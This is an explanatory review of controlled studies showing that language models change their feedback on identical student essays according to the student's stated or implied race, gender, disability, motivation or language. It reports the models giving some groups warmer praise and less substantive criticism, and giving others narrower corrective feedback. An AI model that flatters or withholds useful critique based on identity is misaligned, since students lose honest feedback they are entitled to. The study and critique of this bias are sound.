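The largest proportional increases came from the "Black" label, which raised the share by 180%, and the "Hispanic" label, which more than doubled it. Tan and colleagues write that this was true of the racial labels generally, but the "Asian" label raised the share by 59%, less than the labels for learning disability (102%), English learners (78%) and unmotivated students (74%).

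### Warmer comments for Black, female, unmotivated and learning-disabled students

The marked words in feedback to **Black students** included "great", "excellent" and "powerful", along with "experience", "systemic", "stereotype" and "our". In one typical comment, GPT-4o wrote "Your personal story is powerful!" and suggested connecting the writer's experiences with those of other people. GPT-3.5 took the student's race from the prompt and offered it as material for the essay, proposing a discussion of how community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders".

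These comments contained the words "unclear", "evidence", "claim" and "support" less often than feedback for White students did, and also "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" less often. In Harber's experiments, people were more lenient about the content of a Black student's essay but corrected its mechanics as usual, whereas the models seem to have criticized both less.

Tan and colleagues also say the models assumed that Black students had limited English, but their word lists do little to support this. "Polished" was more common under the "Black" label than under "White", but many words about correct English were less common, so the overall pattern suggests the opposite.

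**Female students.** The models used "love", "wonderful", "appreciate" and "empathy" more often for girls than for boys. They also used "I" and "we" more often. Llama-3.1 8B wrote to one student, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to act as a teacher, suggested that a student explain how volunteering could benefit "girls like us".

Feedback to male students more often included the words "specific", "explain", "example" and "data". GPT-4o advised one of them, "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim." Boys also saw "good" and "interesting" more often than girls did. The models praised both groups, and part of the difference was in the kind of praise, which was more emotional for girls and more restrained for boys.

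**Unmotivated students.** Labeling a student unmotivated raised the share of marked words by 4.26 percentage points, the largest increase in the table. The words included "great", "love", "interesting" and "let's". GPT-4o began one comment with "Interesting start!" and continued, "Let's try to use evidence from the article to support this point."

That comment contains praise but also higher-order constructive criticism. The rest of the list suggests such comments were not unusual, since "why", "how", "specific", "explain" and "convincing" were all more common in feedback to unmotivated students than to motivated ones.

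Feedback to motivated students more often included the words "sentence", "rephrasing", "grammatical", "formal" and "tone". GPT-3.5 wrote to one of them, "Your opening statement is strong, but there are some grammatical errors." Tan and colleagues conclude that motivated students received "direct, higher-level critique", but both sample comments they give for these students concern wording or grammar.

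Some later accounts of the study match the word lists less closely. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*, reports that the models focused more on spelling and grammar when a student was unmotivated, but the lists show the opposite. Tan writes that the models steered these students towards "basic task completion" and away from refining their arguments. That claim is easier to defend, because motivated students more often saw "nuanced", "strengthen" and "further". But a student who has given no reasons may gain more from being asked "why?" than from advice on nuance.

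For **students with a learning disability**, the models more often used "great", "let's", "easier", "shorter" and "simpler". GPT-4o wrote "Great start to your argument!" to one student, then advised splitting a sentence to help readers who struggle with long ones. Tan calls this style "patronizing warmth".

With this label, the models used words about "reasoning", "analysis" and "argument" less often than in their baseline feedback. They also made less use of the critical words "vague" and "abrupt", and of "compelling", which is praise.

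Advice to shorten sentences may help some students. A long, tangled sentence can hide an argument, and a student who struggles with writing may find one concrete instruction easier to act on than a request for deeper analysis. The problem is that the disability label made such advice more common across hundreds of essays, although the prompt did not say what the disability was or how it affected the student's writing.

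### Culture and formal English for Hispanic and Asian students

For Hispanic students, the marked words included "cultural", "family", "background", "English", "vocabulary" and "verb". Llama-3.3 70B wrote to one student, "Remember to use standard English spelling and grammar to convey your argument effectively." The prompt described the student as Hispanic or Latino, not as an English learner.

The cultural references were sometimes less obvious. One essay argued that students might have other important things to do besides community service, and GPT-4o suggested adding an example, such as "family responsibilities". On its own, that is a reasonable suggestion for any eighth-grader. Only a comparison across many essays shows that "family" was more common in feedback for Hispanic students than for White students.

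Feedback to Asian students more often included the words "culture", "respect", "education", "academic" and "mindful". GPT-4o wrote that one student should capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail". A comment by Llama-3.3 70B suggested using a "cultural perspective" to argue that compulsory service would take time from schoolwork. That comment supplied an argument for one side of the debate, based on a stereotype about Asian families, rather than just helping the student express an opinion.

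The words "evidence", "claim", "support" and "counterargument" were less common in feedback to Hispanic and Asian students than in feedback to White students. The models seem to have replaced some comments about argument with remarks about formality and culture. "Error" was also less common for Hispanic students, and "proofread" was less common for both groups, so the models did not correct every kind of mistake more often.

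Tan and colleagues say that Asian and Hispanic students both received more praise, but the evidence is weak, especially for Hispanic students. The list for Asian students includes "great", while the closest words on the Hispanic list are "relatable" and "polished". According to Tan, the models often used "polished" to describe how the writing should sound, so the word is weak evidence of praise.

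Evidence of less criticism is stronger for Asian students than for Hispanic students, because "vague", "unclear" and "confusing" were all less common in feedback to Asian students than in feedback to White students. None of these words is on the corresponding list for Hispanic students.

### More correction for low achievers and English learners

For students who did not meet academic standards, the models more often used "should", "correct", "error", "spelling" and "unclear". GPT-4o wrote to one such student, "This sentence is unclear and contains a spelling error."

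The models gave high achievers more praise and gentler suggestions than they gave low achievers. Feedback to high achievers more often included "great", "excellent" and "compelling", as well as "consider" and "might". Llama-3.3 70B wrote to one, "You raise a compelling argument about the potential benefits of discovering alien life," and then suggested expanding the idea to address counterarguments.

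This is the opposite of what the results for unmotivated students might lead a reader to expect. It also conflicts with a passage in which Tan and colleagues say the models treated high achievers, like White, male and motivated students, as able to handle direct criticism. The Hechinger Report also says that high achievers were more likely to receive direct, critical suggestions. The word lists, which include "depth" and "nuanced" for high achievers, support the claim that the models gave these students more ambitious advice, but not that they gave it more bluntly.

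The word list for low achievers also included "explain", "provide", "support" and "vague", which can belong to higher-order comments, so these students did not receive only surface corrections. Sparks contrasts a high achiever's comment about alien life with feedback that only corrects a struggling writer's spelling and rewrites an unclear sentence, and says the writing was identical. But in the paper, GPT-4o wrote the sample comments for low achievers and Llama wrote the one for a high achiever. The samples illustrate the word lists, but the difference between them could come from the model as well as the achievement label.

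English learners received the narrowest feedback. The marked words in it were almost all about language, including "vocabulary", "apostrophe", "plural" and "tense". One comment by GPT-3.5 reads, in full, "The correct spelling is 'technology'." The words "evidence", "argument", "reasoning" and "counterargument" were less common than in the baseline feedback.

The essay contained the same mistakes whether or not the prompt labeled the student an English learner, but the model commented less on the essay's argument when the label was present. English learners may well need help with plurals and verb tenses, but they could receive more criticism in total and less that helps them improve their arguments.

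In the abstract, Tan and colleagues say that students marked by race, language or disability often received more praise and less substantial criticism. In the discussion, they instead name Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated and learning-disabled students, leaving out English learners. The second list fits the results better, because the marked words for English learners include no clear praise, and "strong" became less common in feedback to them. Tan and Phalen told Fox News that feedback for English learners was "intensely negative and corrective".

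### White students and students without a label

The models' comments to White students focused more often on evidence and the structure of their arguments. Llama-3.3 70B wrote to one, "Try to avoid vague statements like this," and asked for specific arguments supported by the article. This emphasis also made the comments less personal. GPT-3.5 advised one student to avoid the first person and present facts instead of opinions.

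Some of this advice was poor, so more direct feedback is not always better. One assignment asked students to write a letter giving the principal their own view, and the other asked them to imagine that they were NASA scientists talking to someone. Writing as "I" suits both, so a White student who followed this comment might have removed something that the assignment called for.

The "White" label also raised the share of words from the "Black" list by 0.35 percentage points, or 34%, and the share from the "Hispanic" list by 0.31 points, or 18%. Mentioning any race seems to have made the models write a little more about identity. But the "Black" label raised the share of words from the "Black" list by more than five times as much as the "White" label did, so mentioning race in general explains only a small part of that increase.

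Words from the "unmotivated" list, such as "you", "try" and "great", also rose by almost one percentage point even when the prompt described the student as motivated. A model may write more personally whenever the prompt describes the student.

Tan told The Hechinger Report that even the feedback without a label was rather discouraging and focused on corrections. The achievement results are consistent with this. Words from the "low-achieving" list made up 10.6% of the unlabeled feedback, and that share rose 2.4 points when the student was called low-achieving and fell 4.3 points when the student was called high-achieving. By this measure, the unlabeled feedback was closer to what the models wrote to low achievers than to high achievers.

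However, the list includes ordinary words of advice such as "explain", "provide" and "support". A model instructed to help a student revise will use those words often, no matter how it rates the essay. Much of the 10.6% is therefore not disapproval.

If the baseline feedback is too discouraging, moving away from it could help a student. A warmer comment might keep an unmotivated student working if it still explained what to improve. The baseline is therefore useful for measuring change, but it is not a standard of good feedback.

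### Did students get more praise and less criticism?

Much of the press coverage focused on praise and criticism. WIA Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism* reported that girls had received less constructive criticism, and JBHE's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism* reported the same for Black students. Tan and colleagues also say this, but they compared how often the models used particular words and did not count how many comments praised or criticised the essays.

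The evidence for positive feedback bias is fairly direct. The models used words such as "excellent", which nearly always express approval in feedback, more often when told that a Black student had written an essay than when told that a White student had written the same one.

The size of the bias is much less clear. Of the 20 marked words for Black students, only a few, such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful", are plainly praise. Most of the others, such as "historical", "social" and "we", name themes or address the student. The rise from 1.0% to 2.9% therefore measures a change in the whole style of feedback, and praise may account for only a small part of it.

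Individual words can also mislead. Tan and colleagues write that "powerful" appeared only for Black students, but their lists show just that it was among the most distinctive words for Black students and for no other group. "Love", which they associate with girls, is also on the list for unmotivated students.

The evidence for feedback withholding bias is weaker, for three reasons. One is that a model can make the same criticism in different words. The comment that began "Your personal story is powerful!" also suggested that "adding more" about the writer's experiences would make the essay stronger. This points out something missing without using "should", "unclear" or "evidence".

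Another reason is that extra praise lowers the share of every other word. Suppose a model writes 200 words of feedback and uses "evidence" four times. If it adds 50 words of praise and changes nothing else, "evidence" falls from 2% of the feedback to 1.6%, even though the student has lost no advice. Added praise would lower the share of all other words by the same proportion, so it cannot easily explain why some critical words fell much more than others. It could still make the loss of criticism look larger than it was.

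Tan and colleagues measured concentration only for words that became more common. For race and gender, the words that students saw less come from a comparison with White or male students. Without concentration figures for those words, the study cannot show whether a Black student received less advice about evidence than a student whose race the prompt did not mention.

The comparison with the baseline avoids this last problem for learning disability. Words about reasoning and analysis became less common when the label was the only change. This is the study's clearest sign that a group that got warmer feedback also got less higher-order criticism, though it is based on word frequency rather than a count of comments.

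Each reply was already divided into comments on particular passages, so the comments could have been counted by type. Readers who did not know the label could have marked each comment as praise, constructive criticism or both, noted whether the criticism was higher-order or surface, and then compared the totals for each essay. Croft did something similar by measuring the two colours of highlighter separately, and found a significant change in only one.

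### Choosing and measuring words in the same feedback

The figures may be too high because the researchers measured each increase in the same comments from which they had chosen the words. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), a paper on experiments that use text, warns that people can easily justify a pattern in text after seeing it, even if the pattern is random.

The results suggest that exaggeration is a bigger concern for gender than for race. If the labels had no effect and the researchers picked words that happened to be more common for girls than for boys, the frequency of those words would tend to be above the baseline for girls and below it for boys, by about the same amount. The actual figures were 0.58 points above for girls and 0.35 below for boys, so chance may have contributed to both.

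For the "Black" list, the share rose under both the "Black" and "White" labels, but by far more under the "Black" label. Chance word choices cannot easily produce that pattern, because they would tend to push the share up under the "Black" label and down under the "White" label.

To guard against chance, Tan and colleagues also kept only words that appeared at least 30 times and repeated the analysis with different numbers of essays. On average, about 90% of the top 20 words were statistically significant with 300 essays, and all 20 were with the full 600. The themes stopped changing at around 300 essays. These checks make it unlikely that a few odd essays created the lists, but they do not correct the size of the increases.

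The researchers also replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. This offers a partial check because they applied the existing word lists to new comments. Comments for students with names associated with Black people contained more words from the "Black" list. Names that were not male or not White modestly increased the use of words from the lists for learning disability and lack of motivation, which contain "great", "try" and "let's".

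The names had smaller and less consistent effects than the labels. That could mean the original increases were partly inflated, but a name is also a weaker signal than a label. The prompt didn't identify Lakisha as Black, and a model may associate the name with several things.

### How widely the results apply

The results for race and gender depended heavily on the assignment. When the researchers analysed the two assignments separately, only 24% to 38% of the top words for these labels matched, or about five to eight words in a list of 20. For achievement, language, disability and motivation, 63% to 72% matched.

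Tan and colleagues reply that they counted only exact matches and that many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms. If one list had "excellent" and the other "wonderful", the overlap would be zero even though the models were praising students on both topics. This is fair, but it applies to all the labels, so it does not explain why the identity labels overlapped so much less than the others.

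The topics may explain the difference, since an essay about a hill on Mars gives little reason to comment on leadership, responsibility or empathy. Feedback on the Mars essays did include cultural references, however. GPT-3.5 told a student described as Hispanic that "your perspective and cultural background" might affect how the student saw the discovery. The safest conclusion is that the models responded to identity on both topics, but partly in different words.

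The study also found that a label often had about ten times as large an effect on the share of marked words as the writer's actual characteristics or the quality of the essay. For example, labeling a student Black changed that share far more than whether a Black student had actually written the essay. Tan takes this to mean that a label can outweigh the quality of the writing, which is true of the marked words, but the researchers chose those words because their use varied with the label. The quality of an essay might still strongly affect a model's feedback in other ways, such as how many errors it points out.

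No teachers commented on the same essays, so the study cannot show whether the models changed their feedback more than a teacher would have, or whether experienced teachers would have thought the changes unhelpful. Tan and Phalen told Fox News that they objected to praise that replaced substantial criticism, not to feedback that responds to the student. A panel of teachers could have shown how often praise replaced such criticism by rating the comments without seeing the labels.

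The researchers acknowledge that they did not combine labels, so the separate results for "Black" and "female" may not predict the feedback for a Black girl. In the mathematics experiments with human teachers, Black girls and Black boys seemed to receive different kinds of encouragement. When labels are combined, one might also affect a model's feedback more than another, so that "learning disability" hides most of the effect of race.

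The four models were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, though developers could still build tools on it. OpenAI plans to end that access on 14 January 2027. Sparks reports that the four models were common in educational tools such as MagicSchool, so the results probably describe feedback that some real students received.

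Tan and colleagues argue that larger or better-designed models will not solve the problem by themselves. They cite research in which models still made biased associations after developers had tried to remove their biases. In their own experiment, they found the same broad themes in an older and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, but they did not measure whether the changes were smaller in the newer one.

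## Other controlled tests of AI feedback, with stated and implied identity

Several other teams have told language models who produced a piece of work, or hinted at it, and most found that the replies changed with the person's identity. However, some models ignored a student's stated gender, the changes did not always favour the same groups, and almost none of the teams counted praise and criticism. These studies give good support to Stanford's finding that a label can alter feedback, but much less to its finding that certain groups get more praise and less criticism.

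### A test of six models on gender

Du and colleagues ran the test most like Stanford's, though they looked only at gender. They chose 600 student essays containing gendered words such as "he" or "mother". These gendered words made up about one word in 120. They asked six models for feedback: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama-3-8B, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, and a distilled version of R1 (a smaller model trained to imitate it).

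In the stated-gender experiment, the prompt said that John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or, in a neutral version, Alex at a mixed school had submitted the essay for "his", "her" or "their" assignment. Because the name, pronoun and school changed together, the experiment could not separate their effects.

In the word-swapping experiment, the researchers replaced male words with female ones in 300 essays and did the reverse in the other 300. They used a list of 192 word pairs and checked the results by hand.

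They compared the comments using an embedding model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the distance between two comments is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. This distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

With two numbers instead of 3,072, suppose one comment is (3, 4) and the other is (4, 3). Both arrows have length 5.

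Cosine = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Distance = 1 − 0.96 = 0.04

The distance between two comments is the same whichever comes first. If one student reads "excellent argument" and the other reads "weak argument", the distance shows that the comments differ, but not whether the boy or the girl got the praise. It also doesn't distinguish a missing criticism from a reworded one.

Du and colleagues then used a permutation test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. They calculated the average distance between the male and female versions of the comments. Then they pooled the comments, split them at random into two groups, paired them off and recalculated the average, repeating this process 5,000 times. About half of the shuffled pairs contain two comments from the same version, so if gender shifts the comments, the real pairs should be further apart on average than the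 shuffled ones.

The table shows the size of that extra distance in standard deviations.

| Model | Stated gender, boy or girl | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.19 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.00 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
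| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Stating the student's gender changed the feedback from three models and made no detectable difference to the other three. In the three models where feedback changed, comments for both John and Emily also differed from those for Alex, the neutral version, by broadly similar amounts.

Part of the effect may be trivial, because a comment that opens with "Well done, Emily" differs from one that opens with "Well done, John" even if the advice is identical. Removing names and pronouns from the comments before measuring them would show how much of the difference remains.

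The researchers' check on random variation raises another doubt. When they sent 300 unchanged essays to GPT-5 mini twice, the two comments on each essay were 0.1610 apart on average, almost the same as randomly paired comments, which were 0.1612 apart. Two comments on an essay about Venus ought to resemble each other much more than either resembles a comment on driverless cars. Either the measure is barely sensitive to what a comment is about, or the researchers did not match the pairs properly. The test could still detect a general shift between two sets of comments, but it is a poor measure of how much the feedback on any one essay changed.

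### Why swapping words worked in only one direction

Changing male words in an essay to female ones altered the feedback from all six models, including the three whose feedback did not change with stated gender. The swap added 4% to 6% to the usual distance between two comments on an unchanged essay. Changing female words to male ones had almost no effect.

This is odd because both swaps produce the same kind of pair, one essay with male words and one with female words, and the distance between two comments does not depend on which essay was the original. The result must therefore come from which essays the researchers changed, or from how the changed versions read.

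Du and colleagues connect the result to earlier evidence that models treat the male form as a default. But some swaps changed the subject of the essay. One student had written about the "Seagoing Cowboys" from an assigned reading, and the swap turned them into "Seagoing Cowgirls". GPT-4o mini then praised the student's passion for "the Seagoing Cowgirls", a comment that differs from the original partly because it repeats the altered words. By contrast, one essay with female words imagines a woman fixing her hair in a driverless car, which would make equal sense with a man.

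The gendered words also often describe someone other than the author, as when a boy writes about his mother or a girl writes about a cowboy. The experiment gives good evidence that models respond to gendered content, but much weaker evidence that they guessed the writer's gender and treated the writer differently.

### Warmer and more directive comments to girls

To find out what had changed, Du and colleagues read comments by GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B and calculated statistics on 50 samples from each group. Comments linked to girls were more personal and enthusiastic, such as "Your enthusiasm is a major strength" from GPT-4o mini. These comments were also more directive, with advice such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while comments linked to boys more often included suggestions that began "You could".

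Most of the measured differences are tiny. When gender was stated, GPT-4o mini used first-person pronouns 0.16 times per 100 words for girls and 0.08 times for boys. That is double the rate, but only one extra "I" or "we" per 1,250 words. Academic vocabulary made up 5.1% of the words in comments to girls and 5.4% in comments to boys.

On the researchers' measure of language that supports a student's independence, feedback scored 27.1 for girls, 28 for boys and 25.5 for Alex, a student of unstated gender. Because Alex's score was the lowest, the results do not suggest that the model was especially likely to give girls orders.

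One large difference was that Llama-3-8B used "you" and "your" 15.8 times per 100 words after the swap to female words, compared with 8.5 before. This may be because one sample comment refers to "the student", while the other addresses the student directly. But the researchers took their samples from the clusters of comments that differed most clearly, so the average comment probably changed less.

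The Stanford results also show warmer comments to girls, but not more directive ones. In Tan and colleagues' study, girls received gentler suggestions: "consider" and "may" were the two words most distinctive of feedback to girls, while "try" and "explain" were more common for boys. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Neither study counted how many weaknesses the models pointed out.

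### Race, schools and musical taste

Melissa Warr of New Mexico State University led an earlier series of tests that relied mainly on scores. In *Implicit bias in large language models*, Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student. The model gave higher scores when the prompt mentioned race than when it did not, but the scores for Black and White students did not differ significantly.

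Gaps appeared when the description only implied race. *BAIS* (Mishra, 2023), a summary of the preprint, describes substantial differences between students from low-income families or public schools and affluent students at elite private schools. In *Racist or just biased?*, Warr, Mishra and Oster (2024) add that the model gave a higher score to a student described as Black and a lower one to a student who "attended an inner-city school". They suspect OpenAI trained the model to avoid bias when a prompt names a race, but say they cannot prove it.

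"Inner-city school" suggests poverty and weak schooling as well as race, so a lower score could be a response to any of these. The team had the same problem with music. They first changed one word in a passage so that the student liked either classical music or rap. The student who liked classical music received higher scores and, according to Mishra, feedback from Anthropic's Claude that was one grade level harder to read.

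Readers objected that a model might have learned to associate classical music with intelligence. Warr and colleagues therefore repeated the test with country music, which Americans also associate with White listeners but which has less prestige than classical. In 100 replies from each of five models, the effect disappeared. Average scores for the country and rap versions differed by less than two points in every model, and the rap fan scored higher in three of the five. The reading level of the feedback also hardly differed.

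If the models had penalised rap because it suggested a Black student, the rap fan should also have done worse than the country fan, but that didn't happen in the repeat. The result fits a preference for high-status tastes better. Warr and colleagues still see racism in the history that gave classical music its status, but that claim is about where the preference comes from and doesn't show that the models inferred a student's race.

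A later test of maths grading also used hints about social class. In *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, presented at an education conference in April 2026, one student's mother bought quinoa at the expensive grocer Whole Foods, while the other's bought rice at the discount chain Dollar General. The sums and errors were identical, so both versions deserved 67%. Eight models graded each version 30 times.

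GPT-4 Turbo gave the richer student about 2 points more, and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 10 points more. GPT-4o mini gave the richer student slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance. The other five models gave everyone full marks despite mistakes, so their equal scores don't show that they grade fairly. *GenAI and Equity*, a 2025 set of slides by Warr, reports average scores of 97.23 and 95.82 on the same maths problems, both about 30 points too high.

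### When any description changes the comments

*Feedback or Filtering?*, another 2026 conference paper, examined the explanations that models gave for their scores. The researchers sent 652 short pieces of adolescent writing to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V2, first with no description of the writer and then with the writer's race, gender identity, sexual orientation, social class and religion. Some of these details were real, and the researchers assigned others at random.

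Scores rose when the prompt included a description, as they did in Warr, Oster and Isaac's test when the prompt mentioned race. Gemini's rose the most, by about one standard deviation. With a description, the models' explanations also shifted from the writer's emotional insight toward grammar, structure and clarity. The people who sorted the explanations did not know which ones came from prompts with a description.

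This shift from higher-order to surface comments is similar to the Stanford finding for English learners. But the main comparison was between some description and none, so it does not show that one group received better feedback than another. The models were also justifying a score, which may call for different comments than advising on revision does.

Du and colleagues found that a student's gender did not affect Gemini 2.5 Pro's feedback, yet the longer description strongly affected feedback from a preview version of the same model. A school could not conclude from the gender test that the model's feedback doesn't depend on who students are.

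### Are names enough?

Teachers are more likely to leave a student's name on an essay than to type the student's race into a prompt. In the Stanford study, names alone changed the feedback less, and less consistently, than labels did. Tan and colleagues also found that a writer's actual characteristics had small but statistically significant effects on the feedback, even after adjusting for the essay's score. The models may have picked up hints of identity in the writing or responded to differences between the essays that the score did not capture.

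*EduFair-Bench (2026)*, a test of AI tutors in maths, physics and chemistry, found that the effect of names varied by model. GPT-5 mini responded less to names than to stated identity. Llama-3.1 8B, which was also in the Stanford study, showed very little bias when the prompt stated identity, but names that suggested both gender and ethnicity had one of the strongest effects on it. Differences linked to names were about twice as large in physics as in maths or chemistry.

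These figures average the size of each difference without its sign, so, like Du and colleagues' distances, they cannot show which students were favored. Chance alone would also keep such an average above zero, so small values are not evidence of bias.

Outside education, names have sometimes made no detectable difference to AI judgments. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management? (2026)* describes a study in which Vohra and Ravikiran sent models applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking a model to rank the applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

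The same paper describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group. The cues' effects on the models' answers overlapped only partly, and the size and direction of the bias depended on the cue. A model that shows no bias when given names may therefore still show bias in response to labels or to the way a student writes.

### Dialect and language associated with women

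Models respond far more consistently to dialect. Many Black Americans speak African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation (2026)* had 19 models rate texts in this dialect and in standard American English. All 19 rated the African American Vernacular English texts as less professional and their writers as less educated. Sixteen also rated the writers as less intelligent, and this difference was statistically significant in 11 models.

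Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, took 260 statements from an existing collection of tweets and used versions of each in four varieties of English. They calculated how likely each of ten models was to follow a statement with various positive or negative adjectives about a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Users never see these likelihoods. All ten models linked both the African American dialect and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than they did standard American English.

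Standard Nigerian English had more mixed results. The models favoured it over American English when they assessed tenants, but not when they assessed possible roommates. Since it shares a nationality with Nigerian Pidgin but has more prestige, Abdullah and Orji conclude that models respond to the status of a dialect as well as to the identity of its speakers. Warr and colleagues' results for classical and country music point the same way. (A language model produced the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them.)

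Bias is harder to identify in comments on essays. A teacher may reasonably mention a student's use of "he don't" in a formal letter, so a remark about grammar is not necessarily biased. The feedback would be biased if the model also rated the argument as less convincing because of the dialect. None of these dialect experiments tested feedback on essays, so they cannot show whether that happens.

Abdullah and Orji describe a closer parallel, a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 replied to messages in ten varieties of English. Native speakers rated the replies to less prestigious varieties as more condescending and more stereotyped. Replies from GPT-4, the newer model, showed better comprehension of the messages but more stereotyping.

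Bias may also grow when a model sees two students' work together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models (2026)*, models rated the people who wrote tweets one at a time or in pairs, and the bias was stronger in pairs. Warr, Oster and Isaac had similarly noticed that ChatGPT was more likely to show bias when the student's description changed within a single chat. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one conversation might therefore get more biased results than experiments that send each essay separately.

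Language associated with women has subtler effects. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct.

Four models tended to answer the first version in plainer, less formal language. The pattern was clearest for emails and job applications, and only part of it was explained by the models copying the style of the request. When the researchers also asked for a man's or woman's name at the end of the document, the name had almost no effect. A model may therefore treat two students differently because one writes "I think maybe" and the other does not, even if their names make no difference.

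That would affect boys who hedge as well as girls, and plainer comments may be better for a thirteen-year-old. Human judges also found the rewritten requests slightly less realistic than real ones, and the models were drafting documents rather than responding to a student's work.

### GPT-4o's scores for essays by students of different races

ETS, the American testing organisation, looked for bias without giving the model any information about students. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) compared GPT-4o's scores with those of trained human raters. The Hechinger Report gives the results from a draft of the study, which covered 13,121 essays from PERSUADE, the collection that Stanford also used.

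On a scale of 1 to 6, the human raters gave an average score of 3.7 and GPT-4o gave 2.8. GPT-4o scored every group lower, especially Asian American students, who averaged 4.3 from the human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o. The gap was about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students.

The students in each group wrote different essays, so this was not a counterfactual test. One possible explanation, which has little to do with race, is that GPT-4o rarely gave high marks. Human raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, while GPT-4o gave it to only three. A model that avoids high marks will lower scores most for the group that earned the most of them, which in this collection was Asian Americans. Comparing Asian American and White students whose essays received the same human score would help test this explanation.

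Human scores are also an imperfect standard, as Quinn's experiment with teachers showed. Older scoring programs sometimes erred the other way. ETS's e-rater gave students from China, Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did, perhaps because some had memorised well-organised paragraphs that did not answer the question. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* calls the evidence on ChatGPT inconclusive. Scores cannot show whether a student received useful comments.

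### Do newer models show less bias?

The best sign of improvement comes from Du and colleagues, who found that stated gender affected GPT-5 mini about a third as much as it affected the older GPT-4o mini. But swapping male words for female ones affected the two models almost equally. One pair of models is too few to establish a trend, especially since Fleisig and colleagues saw stereotyping increase from one OpenAI model to the next. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models (2026)* cites research on selecting students in which even the direction of the bias changed between model versions.

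The feedback experiments also lag behind the models in use. Education Week noted in June 2026 that Stanford researchers had not tested the newest systems, such as ChatGPT 5.5, Meta's Muse Spark or Claude Opus 4.8. The newest models that Du and colleagues tested, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. A tool that a school buys now may show more or less bias than these experiments found.

The table compares the main tests.

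| Study | Cue | Models | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, names only | Names suggesting race and gender | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama models | Share of marked words | Same broad direction as labels, but weaker and less consistent |
| Du and colleagues, stated gender | Name, pronoun and type of school | Six, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Distance between comments | Change in three models; comments to girls slightly warmer and more directive in samples |
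| Du and colleagues, swapped words | Gendered words in the essay | The same six | Distance between comments | Change in all six from male to female words, none in reverse |
| Warr, Oster and Isaac | Stated race; social class and school | ChatGPT 3.5 | Scores | Higher when the prompt mentioned race; lower for less privileged students |
| Warr and colleagues | Rap or country music | Five, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus | Scores and reading level | No clear difference |
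| *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* | Shops and other signs of class | Eight, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Maths scores | Two favoured the richer student; five gave everyone full marks |
| *Feedback or Filtering?* | Several stated characteristics together | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V2 | Scores and explanations | Higher scores, more attention to grammar and structure |
| *EduFair-Bench* | Names or stated identity | Several, including GPT-5 mini and Llama-3.1 8B | Size of differences in tutoring | Not shown; the stronger cue depended on the model |
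| *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* | African American dialect | 19 | Ratings of texts and authors | Less professional and less educated in all 19 |
| Abdullah and Orji | African American and Nigerian dialects | Ten open-weight models | Probability of adjectives | More negative for African American dialect and Nigerian Pidgin |
| Van Koevering and Field | Language associated with women; names | GPT-4, Gemma, Mistral, Llama | Complexity and formality of replies | Plainer and less formal; no effect of names |
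| Johnson and Zhang | None; real students' essays | GPT-4o | Scores compared with human raters | Lower for everyone, most of all for Asian Americans |

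## Why a language model might praise more and criticise less

A counterfactual test can show that a label changed a model's comments, but not why. The model might be imitating human writing, or tailoring its comments because of how the prompt is worded. Developers might also have trained it in a way that rewards agreeable answers, or trained it so hard against prejudice that it now favours some groups. Several of these explanations could be true at once, because developers train a model in stages and each stage can add its own bias.

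### Imitation of human writing

Tan and colleagues favour this explanation. "They are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit," Tan told The Hechinger Report.

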